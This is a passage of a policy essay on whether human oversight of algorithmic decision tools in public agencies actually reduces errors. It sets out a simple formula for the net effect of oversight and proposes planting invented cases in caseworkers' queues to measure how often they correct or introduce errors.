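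The proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose the tool, but it has drawbacks. It requires strong evidence before adoption, while short experiments leave out the workload and fear of blame that shape decisions in practice. A randomised pilot would produce better evidence, but only by using the tool on real families. The burden of proof is also uneven, because an agency would not have to show that its staff decide well without the tool. Green replies that rejecting an algorithm does not mean keeping the status quo, since agencies can pursue other reforms. In an underfunded office, though, the existing process may be the realistic alternative.

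### What an agency would have to show

The main reply to Green is that human judgement has corrected errors in some settings. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's staff were less likely to follow miscalculated scores than correct ones. In the later Colorado trial, children came to less harm when teams had a score. These results show that useful oversight is possible, but an agency cannot assume that its own staff will do as well, because the Polish counsellors also had the right to decide and hardly ever used it.

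To find out, an agency needs to know how often the tool is wrong (*e*), what share of its wrong outputs officials correct (*c*), and what share of its right outputs they replace with wrong decisions (*f*). Compared with following the tool every time, oversight changes the share of correct decisions by:

e × c − (1 − e) × f

Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Officials correct half of those errors, which is 50, but wrongly override 5 percent of the 900 right outputs, which is 45. Oversight prevents five errors overall. If a better version of the tool gets only 50 cases wrong and the officials behave the same way, they correct 25 errors and introduce about 48. Oversight now adds errors overall, so an agency should repeat the test whenever the tool changes.

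One way to measure these figures, which cannot be worked out from an override rate, is to plant errors. The EDPS describes how airport security systems insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans, then tell screeners whether they spotted the weapons. A benefits agency could mix invented applications into its caseworkers' ordinary queue, some with a wrong recommendation and some with a right one. This would test staff under their normal workload without putting a real applicant at risk. The agency should also compare results for different groups of applicants, since officials might correct errors for some and add them for others.

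The calculation gives all errors equal weight, though they are rarely equally serious. It also compares oversight only with obeying the tool, so the agency would need a comparison group of officials working without the tool to know whether to use the tool at all. And it leaves out reasons for involving an official other than accuracy, such as giving a citizen someone who will listen and answer for the decision. Green stresses that even perfect error correction would not justify a tool that violates people's rights.

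None of the policies Green surveyed required agencies to test people and algorithms together before launch. M-25-21 requires testing that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". An agency could read this as requiring tests with the officials who will use the tool, or only tests of the software.
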